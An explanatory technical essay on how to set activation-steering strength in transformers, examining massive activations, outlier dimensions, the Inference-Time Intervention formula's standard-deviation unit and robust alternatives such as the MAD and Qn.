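# How to set the strength of a steering vector when transformer activations contain extreme outliers

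## Steering vectors, steering strength and extreme activations

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, the user adds a fixed vector, called the steering vector, to its internal state. This shifts the model's output in a chosen way, for example by making the model more polite or less inclined to refuse requests. Making a steering vector takes only some example texts and a little arithmetic, but the procedure doesn't determine how large the vector should be. The user must choose the size carefully, because a small vector may change nothing and a large one may ruin the output.

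One common rule sets a steering vector's size in standard deviations of the model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state. This is sensible when there are no extreme outliers, but in many models a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest, and these outliers inflate the standard deviation.

### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, keeps one vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

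h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

where F is whatever the block computes. The running total is the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, it has 4,096 coordinates per token and runs through 32 layers. An activation is a single number in it: one coordinate, at one token, after one layer. Since the blocks only add, anything that enters the stream early stays in the sum until a later block cancels it. That goes for a steering vector too.

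The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to take the average residual stream activation at one layer on texts that show the behaviour and subtract the average on texts that do not. This is called the difference in means. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) did this with word forms. They subtracted the average activation on words ending in "-ed" from the average on words ending in "-ing", and added the result to the activation of a word such as "jumped". They then checked whether a simple classifier they had trained to identify grammatical forms from activations now labelled the word as an "-ing" form.

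The edit itself is one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the token's vector, v the steering vector and α the steering coefficient, the number that sets the strength. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that a model had only three coordinates. At some layer its activations average (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) on polite replies and (1.4, 0.2, 0.5) on rude ones, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Take a token at h = (1, 0, 2) and set α = 2:

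h′ = (1, 0, 2) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, 1.6, 2)

The third coordinate stays put, because politeness made no difference there.

Two measurements, the norm and the projection, describe the change. The norm of a vector is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. It is 1 for v and about 2.24 for h. The projection of an activation is how far it lies along a given direction. It equals the sum of the products of the activation's coordinates and the matching coordinates of a vector of length 1 in that direction. The edit raises the token's projection on v from 0.6 to 0.6 × 2.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.6. The increase of 2 is α times the length of v.

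### Why the coefficient needs a unit

We can't tell from the equation whether α = 2 is a large strength, partly because α multiplies v, and v can have any length. If the polite and rude averages were five times farther apart, v would have length 5, and α = 2 would move the token by 10 instead of 2.

Dividing v by its own length fixes this, but the effect still depends on the length of h. In most current models, each block first rescales the token's vector to a standard length, a step called RMSNorm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) writes it as √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of h. Multiplying h by ten therefore doesn't change the block's input, which depends only on the direction of h. Adding a steering vector of length 2 changes that direction a lot when h has length 2.24, but very little when h has length 200.

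A user might also compare the push with the usual spread of projections on the steering direction. The standard deviation, σ, measures this spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance between the projections of a sample of activations and their mean. If σ is 0.5, a push of 2 is four standard deviations and moves the token's activation well outside the usual range. If σ is 20, the same push is a tenth of a standard deviation.

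That reading depends on the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, so two standard deviations marks the edge of the ordinary range. In a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are far more common, it no longer marks that edge. Excess kurtosis is a common measure of heavy tails. It is based on the average fourth power of deviations from the mean and equals zero for a normal distribution. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, measured an excess kurtosis of 81 in an ordinary transformer with 160 million parameters.

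A coefficient alone is a poor measure of steering strength, as Li and Subramani's experiment shows. They tried coefficients of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 100 on every model, although the largest activations they recorded were near 8,000 in one model and between 30 and 40 in others. The formula in their appendix also applies the coefficient only to the average that they subtract, so a higher coefficient changes the vector's direction as well as increasing its length. Most models still showed flip rates of 98% to 100%. But the experiment tested the classifier's label, not generated text, so these rates are no evidence that a model could still write normally at any of these strengths.

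### Massive activations

Extreme activations come in two kinds that are easily confused. The first kind occurs at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined the residual stream in a middle layer. Among roughly 40,000 activations, at most four stood out. The largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2 and a magnitude of 1.1 was enough to rank in the top 1%. They called these outliers massive activations and defined them loosely as activations with a magnitude above 100 that is also at least about a thousand times the median.

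In LLaMA2-7B, the extreme activations occurred only at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared at the output of the second layer and stayed nearly constant until the thirtieth. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B, whose largest value was 7,100, also had them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

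To test whether these massive activations affect the model's output, the same team overwrote them at the layer where they first appeared and ran the remaining layers as usual. They mainly measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Setting the four values to zero in LLaMA2-7B sent perplexity to infinity and reduced mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no damage. When the team instead set the massive activations to their average over 100 other texts, perplexity on one standard corpus stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%.

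So the model depends on these values being present, but they carry almost no information about the text. They act like a bias, the constant b in y = Wx + b. Across 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of only 141. This matters for any unit of steering strength based on spread. The coordinate containing this activation varies little relative to its size among first tokens, but pooling them with all other tokens makes it appear to vary enormously. That variation reflects only which tokens have extreme values, not what the text means.

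Once massive activations appear, attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them, which are called sink tokens. In 2024 experiments by Sun and colleagues, the sink tokens contributed almost the same vector to every later token, which amounts to adding a constant to the output of the attention block. The researchers then trained a small GPT-2 model with extra learnable parameters that could supply such a constant directly. It performed as well as the ordinary version and developed no massive activations.

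*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the outliers act as a scaling factor that depends on context, not as a fixed bias. The attention going to sink tokens varies between 20% and 95% from case to case, and the vectors these tokens pass on are unusually small. Attention to a sink therefore adds almost nothing to a head's output, so the head can scale that output up or down by attending less or more to the sink. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the activation can be constant while the way attention uses it varies. Which account is right makes little difference to the choice of unit for steering strength, since on either one the extreme activation does not represent the content of the text.

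### How massive activations form

The mechanism that produces extreme activations is fairly well understood, at least in the Llama and Qwen families. Nothing precedes the first token, so it can attend only to itself, and its attention output is the same linear function of its vector in every prompt. Sun et al. (2026) found that this function turns the vector toward one direction. An early feed-forward block then amplifies the vector's component along that direction, roughly in proportion to the square of the overlap, and writes the result to a few fixed coordinates. Full stops and line breaks develop extreme activations in the same way because they attend mostly to themselves in early layers. Near the end of the network, another block cancels the extreme activations by writing almost the same values with the opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately,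 the fourth of 64 blocks creates the extreme activations and the sixty-second cancels them.

When the team put each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, 99.77% of them developed massive activations, so the identity of the first token barely matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the onset to a single layer rather than slow accumulation, although the 2024 measurements include models, such as Phi-2, in which the values build up over many layers. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), the jump in magnitude comes two layers before the jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in a Llama model.

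### Outlier dimensions

The second kind of extreme is the outlier dimension, a coordinate of the residual stream that is unusually large, or unusually variable, across many tokens. Tim Dettmers and colleagues described such coordinates in 2022, in work on storing models at lower numerical precision. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens, in nearly every text. In 2024, Sun and colleagues applied this criterion and found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which held massive activations.

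In some models, the same coordinate has massive activations and is also an outlier dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models. In Qwen3-235B, activations at coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token, and those at coordinate 1423 are also large at most other tokens. The two phenomena are still distinct, because each occurs without the other. For example, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS have outlier dimensions but no prominent massive activations.

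Qiu and colleagues think outlier dimensions work through RMSNorm, which divides the whole vector by its length, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller. A learned weight then multiplies each coordinate. In one of their models, the weight at the outlier dimension was as low as 0.004, while most weights were near 1, which nearly removes the outlier from the block's input. In the last layer, such coordinates may also add a constant push toward frequent tokens, according to a finding cited in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026).

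Massive activations and outlier dimensions require different remedies when setting steering strength. Computing a unit of strength requires a calibration sample, meaning the texts and token positions that supply the activations. Leaving out the sink tokens removes the massive activations from that sample, but not an outlier dimension, which is present at nearly every token. An outlier dimension may be large without varying much. It then inflates any unit based on the norm, because it lengthens nearly every token's vector, but adds little to the standard deviation, which measures only distance from the mean.

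### Which newer models have massive activations

Most open models have massive activations, but not all do, and whether a model has them can depend on how it is tested. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, surveyed some twenty models using the 2024 definition, with particular attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker that many models expect at the start of every text. Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models had massive activations with this marker and none without it. In the Gemma-3 models, the values exceeded 65,504, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations, though an earlier OLMo model did.

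When Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test, perplexity on the same kind of text rose from 5.13 to about 8,977 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 4.99 to 26 million in Mistral-7B. It rose only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. The dependence seen in two LLaMA2 models in the 2024 experiments is therefore common but not universal. Setting the values to their means was again nearly harmless in almost every case, which supports the constant-bias reading more broadly than the zeroing result does. They also found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models, so dropping the first token would not remove all of them in those models.

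Massive activations also occur in newer models that mix full attention with substitutes that need less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. The values spike just before each full-attention layer instead of forming a plateau across the middle layers, though the spikes merge into a plateau as full attention becomes more frequent. A unit of steering strength measured at one layer of such a model may therefore be badly wrong for the next. In six smaller hybrids, deleting the four largest coordinates at the input to each full-attention layer cut accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6% relative to the unmodified models.

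This finding also bears on Qwen3-Next, a similar hybrid, for which Qiu and colleagues report a maximum of only 38.5. Their plots average over all layers, which would shrink a spike that occurs in only a few. The low figure may still be right, since Qwen3-Next has gates on its attention output, and Su and colleagues found that such gates greatly shrink the spikes, though they do not remove them.

Li and Subramani's measurements seem to conflict with other reports of massive activations in Llama-3-8B. They found maxima near 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but maxima of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, and only in the final layers. Yet the 2024 study shows massive activations in LLaMA3-8B, the vocabulary test produced them with nearly every possible first token, and *House of Cards* (2024) reports them for the Llama-3 family at the first position and at the BOS token.

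Li and Subramani probably missed Llama 3's massive activations because they never sampled the token that carries them. They recorded activations only at the words they were studying, which in English were nouns, verbs and adjectives, so their sample excluded BOS tokens and full stops. Llama 3's tokenizer normally puts a BOS token first, and the massive activations would occur there. Qwen2.5 does not use a BOS token, so the first word of the sentence takes the first position, and its massive activations were recorded whenever it was a noun, verb or adjective. This is an inference, because the paper does not state whether the inputs included a BOS token. It does not apply to OLMo-2-7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations even with the BOS token included. If the inference is right, the largest values in two samples from the same Llama model could differ by a factor of ten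 or more solely because the samples include different tokens.

### Whether training can remove them

Training can greatly shrink massive activations, often without visible harm to the model. The best evidence comes from 2026 experiments in which Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one feature of the training recipe at a time.

| Change to the recipe | Perplexity | Largest activation |
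|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| No weight decay (a penalty on large weights) | 10.4 | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 1,848 |
| Loss counted only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for attention's queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 |
| A learned gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 186 |

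Two of these models predict text about equally well, with perplexities of 10.0 and 10.1, but their largest activations differ by a factor of more than 400. The size of a model's extreme activations evidently does not indicate how good the model is. It depends on choices that someone who later steers the model did not make and may not know about.

Attention sinks can occur without extreme activations. In the two models with extra normalization, sink tokens received nearly the same share of attention as in the baseline, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also describes a strong sink without large activation outliers. A model can therefore have a sink token that poses no problem for the unit used to measure steering strength.

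Not every remedy for massive activations works in every model. When Owen and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model the extra parameters that had removed them from GPT-2, its maximum activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Rescaling the weights during training lowered the maximum to 235, but the median also fell, from 0.8 to 0.2, so the ratio of maximum to median stayed above a thousand. Using both methods lowered the maximum to 158 and brought the ratio below that threshold, and average accuracy on later tests rose from 50.3% to 52.0%.

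Studies disagree about whether extreme activations can be removed without making the model worse. Sun et al. and Qiu et al. both replaced normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. In Sun et al.'s models, the largest activation fell to 153 and perplexity did not get worse. In Qiu et al.'s, it fell to 73, but the training loss was much worse, and training failed at the learning rate that suited the ordinary model. The learning rate probably explains much of the difference, because Sun et al.'s baseline used a low one, close to the only rate at which Qiu et al.'s modified model would train. Qiu et al. also tried capping activations directly, but training failed with a cap of 100 or less. Adding a learned gate after each normalization step reduced the extremes and slightly improved the loss. It seems important that some part of the network does the rescaling, and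 large activations are one way to do it.

Vemula interprets the evidence as showing that massive activations are functional and return wherever the model's answer is read out. The test used a network with two residual streams, one for scratch work and one that only accumulates the answer. An outlier at a fixed coordinate appeared in the answer stream too, concentrated on the first token. But the models had only 160 and 290 million parameters, and in the larger ordinary model the dominant coordinate was about the same size at the first token as on average over all tokens (a ratio of 1.01), which is characteristic of an outlier dimension. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about massive activations than the paper's title suggests.

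The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights during training, may also cause activation outliers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, names adaptive optimizers such as the widely used Adam as a main source, and describes a recipe that eliminates the outliers by combining a different optimizer with two other changes. Changing the optimizer alone was not enough. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also traces outliers at fixed coordinates to the optimizer more than to the architecture. These findings don't help someone who wants to steer an existing model, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3.5, and has to take its activations as they are.

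### Rare extremes and a squared measure of spread

Rare extreme values can dominate the standard deviation because it squares each value's distance from the mean before averaging and taking the square root. For example, suppose 999 of 1,000 projections scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the last, from a first token, equals 1,000. That one value contributes about 1,000²/1,000 = 1,000 to the variance, and all the others together contribute about 1, so the standard deviation is about 32. A steering strength of two standard deviations then shifts each token's projection by about 63, although most projections lie between −2 and 2.

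This example assumes that the massive activation lies along the steering direction, which may not be the case. If a steering vector had zeros at coordinates 1415 and 2533, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B would not affect the projections onto it, and a sample without sink tokens would not contain those activations at all. Even an inflated standard deviation would not harm a user who tuned the steering strength by trial and error. It would matter to one who took "two standard deviations" from one layer or model and relied on it in another. The question is whether a measure of spread that squares deviations, and so gives rare extremes great weight, is a sound unit of steering strength.

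## The case for measuring strength in standard deviations

The main argument for measuring strength in standard deviations is that the unit adjusts to whichever part of the network the user steers. A steering vector of fixed length can be many standard deviations long in one layer and a fraction of one in another. Setting the strength in standard deviations keeps the vector the same size relative to each layer's normal variation.

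During training, later layers learned to use the variation along each direction. If activations differ by only a few tenths, the weights applied to them must be large for the differences to have an effect, while small weights are enough if activations differ by tens. A shift of one σ should therefore have a similar effect in both cases. Using σ also has an advantage over units based on the length of the activation, because σ doesn't depend on the average. Among tokens that carry a massive activation, for example, σ measures only the small variation around a large constant.

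Measuring strength in standard deviations (σ) corrects exactly for changes in activation scale that leave the model's computation unchanged. If we multiply a component's output by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the model computes the same thing as before. A push of 2σ becomes ten times larger, so it has the same effect through the smaller weights, while a push of fixed length has only a tenth of its former effect. Similar differences in scale occur in practice. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, reports activation lengths of about 430 in a compressed 4-bit copy of a Qwen model and about 50 in 16-bit models, so a strength of 60 in the 4-bit model corresponds to about 7 in the 16-bit models.

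Other relative units share this property. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's length and claims that a given fraction means the same in every layer and model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar claim for the class gap, the distance between the average activations with and without the behaviour. These claims and the one for σ can all be true only if lengths, class gaps and standard deviations change in proportion from layer to layer.

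### How Inference-Time Intervention works

The formula that uses σ as a unit comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, who wanted to make language models more truthful. Their method, ITI, steers attention heads, which work in parallel inside each attention block. LLaMA-7B, their main test model, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. For each token, a head produces a vector of 128 numbers, and a matrix converts this into a vector of 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream.

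Li and colleagues first looked for heads whose output differs between true and false statements. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with about three true and four false answers. They paired every question with each of its answers, ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through the model, and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head they then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from this output whether the answer is true. On pairs they had not seen, many probes did no better than chance, while the best was right 83.3% of the time. ITI steers only the K heads with the most accurate probes.

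Each of these heads needs a direction θ, a vector of length 1. The researchers tried the probe's own weights and the difference in means between true and false answers, and the difference in means worked better. They projected the head's recorded outputs on θ and took the standard deviation, σ. While the model writes its answer, ITI changes the attention step for every new token to

h_new = h_old + Σ Q(a + ασθ)

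The sum runs over the heads in the layer, each with its own output a, matrix Q, spread σ and direction θ. Heads outside the chosen K get no push. Since the pushes don't depend on the token, they add up to one constant vector per layer, which a user can permanently add to the model's bias weights.

Measuring strength in standard deviations lets a user who steers K heads set one α instead of choosing K strengths. The shift to each head is α times its σ, so a head whose output varies more gets a proportionally larger shift.

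### Settings and results

Li and colleagues chose K = 48 and α = 15 after trying a range of values on a tenth of the questions. Their main score was the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model could not score well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. As the strength increased, the score rose and then fell.

ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5% using directions estimated from 5% of the questions. Two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions also improved, Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% and Vicuna from 51.5% to 74.0%. Without further tuning, the LLaMA-7B directions and settings from TruthfulQA also raised multiple-choice accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

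The researchers measured side effects on ordinary web text using cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far steering moves the model's next-token probabilities, so it is zero for an unsteered model. Steering raised LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy from 2.16 to 2.48, which means about 38% higher perplexity, and gave a KL divergence of 0.40. It raised Vicuna's cross-entropy from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly doubles perplexity, and gave a KL divergence of 1.41. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the same 5% of questions gave a KL divergence of only 0.01, but the fine-tuned model scored just 36.1%.

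Li and colleagues also searched for the best α with other directions and other ways of choosing what to steer. These are their results for LLaMA-7B:

| What they steered | Best α | Score | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 2.16 | 0 |
| Best heads, random direction | 20 | 31.2% | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Best heads, direction found without true/false labels | 5 | 33.4% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
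| Best heads, probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Best heads, difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 2.19 | 0.08 |
| Single coordinates from any head | 15 | 39.2% | 4.01 | 1.95 |

The table reports each row only at its best α, so it doesn't show how KL divergence grows with α along any one direction. A push of 20σ gave a KL divergence of 0.02 in a random direction and 0.27 along the difference in means. A direction related to truth ought to affect the output more than a random one, so this gap doesn't refute the use of σ, but it does mean that a user can't tell from α alone how much a model's predictions will change.

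The best α also depends on the number of heads steered, K. It fell from 20 to 5 when Li and colleagues steered every head, presumably because the effects of steering each head add up. Values of α are therefore comparable only at the same K, and the right K may differ between models. In DeepSeek-7B-Chat, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trained a probe on each of 960 heads to predict a related quantity, how far the model's confidence in an answer departs from its correctness. The best 48 heads held only 15.8% of the total signal. *LocUS* (2026), which used ITI as a baseline, likewise found high probe accuracy spread widely across heads and layers.

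### Head outputs and the residual stream

Extreme activations may affect ITI's σ less than the formula suggests, because σ is computed from head outputs, and only at the last token of each pair. The residual stream holds massive activations, but head outputs probably don't. RMSNorm rescales each token's vector before a head reads it, so a value of 2,622 doesn't reach the head at that size. The head's output is then a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that add up to 1, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. An, Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors computed from sink tokens are unusually small, so a sink token in the sample would be more likely to contribute a small output than a huge one. This is an inference from how attention works, and direct measurements of head outputs along a steering direction would be better evidence.

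Sampling the last token of each question-and-answer pair gives some further protection, since that token is never the first in the text. But it can be a full stop, and in LLaMA2-7B the first full stop or line break may also have massive activations. TruthfulQA's answers end in a full stop in one version of the dataset and often lack one in another, so the choice of version could affect which tokens are sampled.

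A user who moves the formula to the residual stream may lose both protections. If the sample covers all tokens and the steering direction overlaps with the extreme coordinates, σ can be far larger than the spread among ordinary tokens. Sampling only the last token would avoid most massive activations, but not outlier dimensions. Because each layer now gets one push instead of several, σ also no longer balances heads against one another and only helps to compare layers or models.

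Recent examples of the exact ITI formula in the residual stream are hard to find, and researchers who steer there tend to choose related units. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) scales its vector by the spread of the concept signal so that strengths are comparable across models, but it measures spread with ranges rather than standard deviations. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses standard deviations to combine several directions into one, then sets the strength as a multiple of the largest projection in a validation sample, trying multiples from 0.1 to 40. The largest projection depends on a single value, so it is even more sensitive to outliers than σ, although the paper measures it only at the last token of each prompt.

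### Current use of the formula

The formula is still used on head outputs. IBM's steering toolkit includes it, and the accompanying notebook, *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, repeats the settings K = 48 and α = 15 for LLaMA-7B. The toolkit always multiplies the direction by σ, the standard deviation of the projections. Users can collect activations from all tokens instead of only the last one, which changes the sample used to compute σ but leaves α the same.

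A newer method, *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), keeps the formula but chooses the direction separately for each input. It sorts each head's outputs for true and false answers into clusters and steers between matched clusters. The paper defines σ as the "head-wise standard deviation", which could mean the standard deviation along the steering direction or over all of the head's values. These can differ a good deal if the head's outputs vary more in some directions than in others, so two papers with the same formula may measure strength in different units.

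Wang and colleagues also ran ordinary ITI on six newer models and tried α = 2, 4 and 6. The best value was 2 for Llama2 7B, 4 for Mistral 7B and Gemma2 2B, and 6 for Qwen2.5 7B, Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B. These values span a threefold range, which a defender of σ could call modest, but the real differences may be larger because three of the models did best at 6, the highest value tried. The number of steered heads also varied, from 24 to 64.

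ITI raised the score by an average of 16.2% across the six models, compared with the same models without steering. In Llama2 7B, however, even the best α, which was the smallest tested, lowered the score from 0.567 to 0.509. Truthful answers rose from 93.7% to 95.7%, while informative ones fell from 63.0% to 54.9%.

### How far 15σ is from normal variation

The usual setting, α = 15, is hard to reconcile with the idea that σ keeps steering within the model's normal range. In a normal distribution, practically no value lies 15σ from the mean. In any distribution with a finite σ, however heavy its tails, at most one value in 225 can lie that far out, because otherwise the average squared deviation would exceed σ².

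If the projections for true and false answers were both normal with equal spread, the best head's probe accuracy of 83.3% would put their averages about 1.4σ apart. A push of 15σ would then be about eleven times that gap, and a larger multiple in the other heads. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* uses this gap as its unit and tries strengths of at most 2, although it steers whole layers instead of selected heads.

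Li and colleagues reply that models tolerate such pushes, since 20σ along the random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's behaviour. They think a push on a single head can hardly disrupt fluency or knowledge, while coordinated pushes on many heads can shift something broader, such as the tendency to tell the truth. The random-direction result is good evidence that leaving the normal range isn't harmful in itself, but it is weaker evidence about the directions people use, because the same 20σ along the difference in means had more than ten times the effect on KL divergence.

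σ can serve as a unit of measurement without limiting the size of a push, but the original argument for σ is weaker when pushes are very large. Later layers learned to respond to variation of the size that occurs in ordinary text. Nothing in their training determines how they respond to a push of 15σ, so there is less reason to expect pushes of that size to have similar effects in different heads.

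Some researchers do check that steering keeps activations within their usual range. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, 94.2% of the steered coordinates stayed within 3σ of their usual averages at the highest strength, compared with 99.7% of values in a normal distribution. This check is also a poor measure of the shift along the steering direction itself, because a push spread evenly over many coordinates moves each of them only slightly. If all 4,096 coordinates of a residual stream varied equally and independently, a push of 15σ along such a direction would move each one by 15/√4,096, or about 0.23σ, so every coordinate could look normal while the projection onto that direction was far outside its usual range.

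### Whether one α suits every model and question

Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best α. They recommended choosing it by trial and error, with higher values for users who care most about avoiding false answers. Three years later, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) still describes the choice as largely heuristic. If σ gave α a fixed meaning, a good value for one model might carry over to another with less searching.

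Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned models based on LLaMA, allow a rough test of this. Li and colleagues report no separate α for either. If both received 15σ, the same nominal strength changed Vicuna's predictions more than twice as much as Alpaca's, as measured by KL divergence (1.41 against 0.61).

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) found ITI very sensitive to the model, the layer and the strength. In the attention layers of Gemma2-2B, the best strength was 8 for reducing toxic language and about 5 for making the model write about a chosen concept. In Llama3-8B, it was 3 for reducing toxic language. These numbers may not be in standard deviations, because the paper's summary of the ITI formula leaves out σ.

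The best strength also varies from question to question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LITO*, applied ITI to Llama2-Chat-7B at α = 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. The model answered different questions correctly at different strengths, and it answered some, such as "What flag is red and has a gold star?", correctly at none of them. Their method generates an answer at each strength and uses a trained classifier to pick one or decline to answer. Their score combines accuracy with truthfulness, and declining counts as truthful. On Natural Questions, the score was 29.2 without steering, 31.7 with ITI at its best single strength and 38.8 with their method. Some of that gain may come from declining to answer. On TruthfulQA, the best single strength scored slightly higher than their method, at 49.9 against 49.6.

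The formula in *LITO* also omits σ, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the unit either. A defender of standard deviations can add that the problem affects any fixed strength, whatever its unit. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which using one coefficient for varied inputs gave poor results. Rescaling every push by the same factor wouldn't help when one question needs a weaker push than another.

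Measuring σ in advance creates another difficulty. ITI steers heads in many layers at once, but its σ values come from an unsteered model. Steering early layers changes the inputs to later heads, as Wang and colleagues point out for their own method, and may change the spread of those heads' outputs. A push of 15σ in a late layer may then be more or less than 15 standard deviations of the head's output under steering. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models* avoids this by estimating its edits one layer at a time, with the earlier edits already in place.

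The most useful test would be to run ITI with and without σ, for example by shifting every selected head by the same length and retuning the overall strength. Li and colleagues compared directions and ways of selecting heads, but they didn't compare σ with another unit. Their results are evidence that ITI makes models more truthful, but they don't show how much of the improvement depends on measuring strength in standard deviations.

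## The case for robust measures of spread

A user who distrusts σ in ITI's formula can replace σ with a robust measure of spread, which a few extreme values can barely change. The push is then α times that measure. Statisticians worked out the properties of these measures decades ago, but it is much less certain how useful they are as units of steering strength.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their standard deviation is 0.035. If someone records the fourth as 63.1 by mistake, the standard deviation rises to 25.41, but the median absolute deviation (MAD) stays at 0.044. The MAD is the median distance of the data from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation on normal data. In the faulty data the median is 6.28, and the distances from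 it are 0.01, 0.06, 0.03, 56.82 and 0. The median distance is 0.03, which gives a MAD of 0.044.

The same would happen with projections on a steering direction. In the earlier example, one extreme projection among 1,000 raised the standard deviation from 1 to about 32. The MAD would stay at about 1, so a strength of two MADs would move every token by about 2, whereas two standard deviations would move it by about 63.

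### The main estimators

The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the first and third quartiles, so it spans the middle half of the data. The trimmed variance is the variance of what remains after discarding a fixed share of the largest and smallest values. The winsorized variance is the variance after replacing each of those extreme values with the nearest value that trimming would have kept.

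Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux introduced two further measures, Sn and Qn, in 1993. Both use the distances between pairs of values, so they don't need a centre. Sn takes each value's median distance from the others and then the median of those medians. Qn sorts all the pairwise distances and picks the one about a quarter of the way up.

The choice among robust measures of spread depends on their breakdown point and efficiency. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make the estimate take any value. Efficiency is the estimate's precision on clean, normally distributed data, relative to that of the standard deviation. An efficiency of 37% means the estimate from 1,000 values is about as precise as a standard deviation from 370.

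| Measure | Formula | Constant to match σ | Breakdown point | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(xᵢ − mean)² / (n − 1)) | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| MAD | median of abs(xᵢ − median) | 1.4826 | 50% | 36.7% |
| IQR | Q₃ − Q₁ | 0.7413 | 25% | 37% |
| Sn | medianᵢ of medianⱼ of abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) | 1.1926 | 50% | 58.2% |
| Qn | k-th smallest abs(xᵢ − xⱼ) for i < j, where k = h(h − 1)/2 and h = n/2 rounded down, plus 1 | 2.2191 | 50% | 82.3% |
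| Square root of trimmed variance, 1% cut from each end | standard deviation of the kept values | 1.070 | 1% | 94% |
| The same, 10% cut from each end | as above | 1.511 | 10% | 63% |
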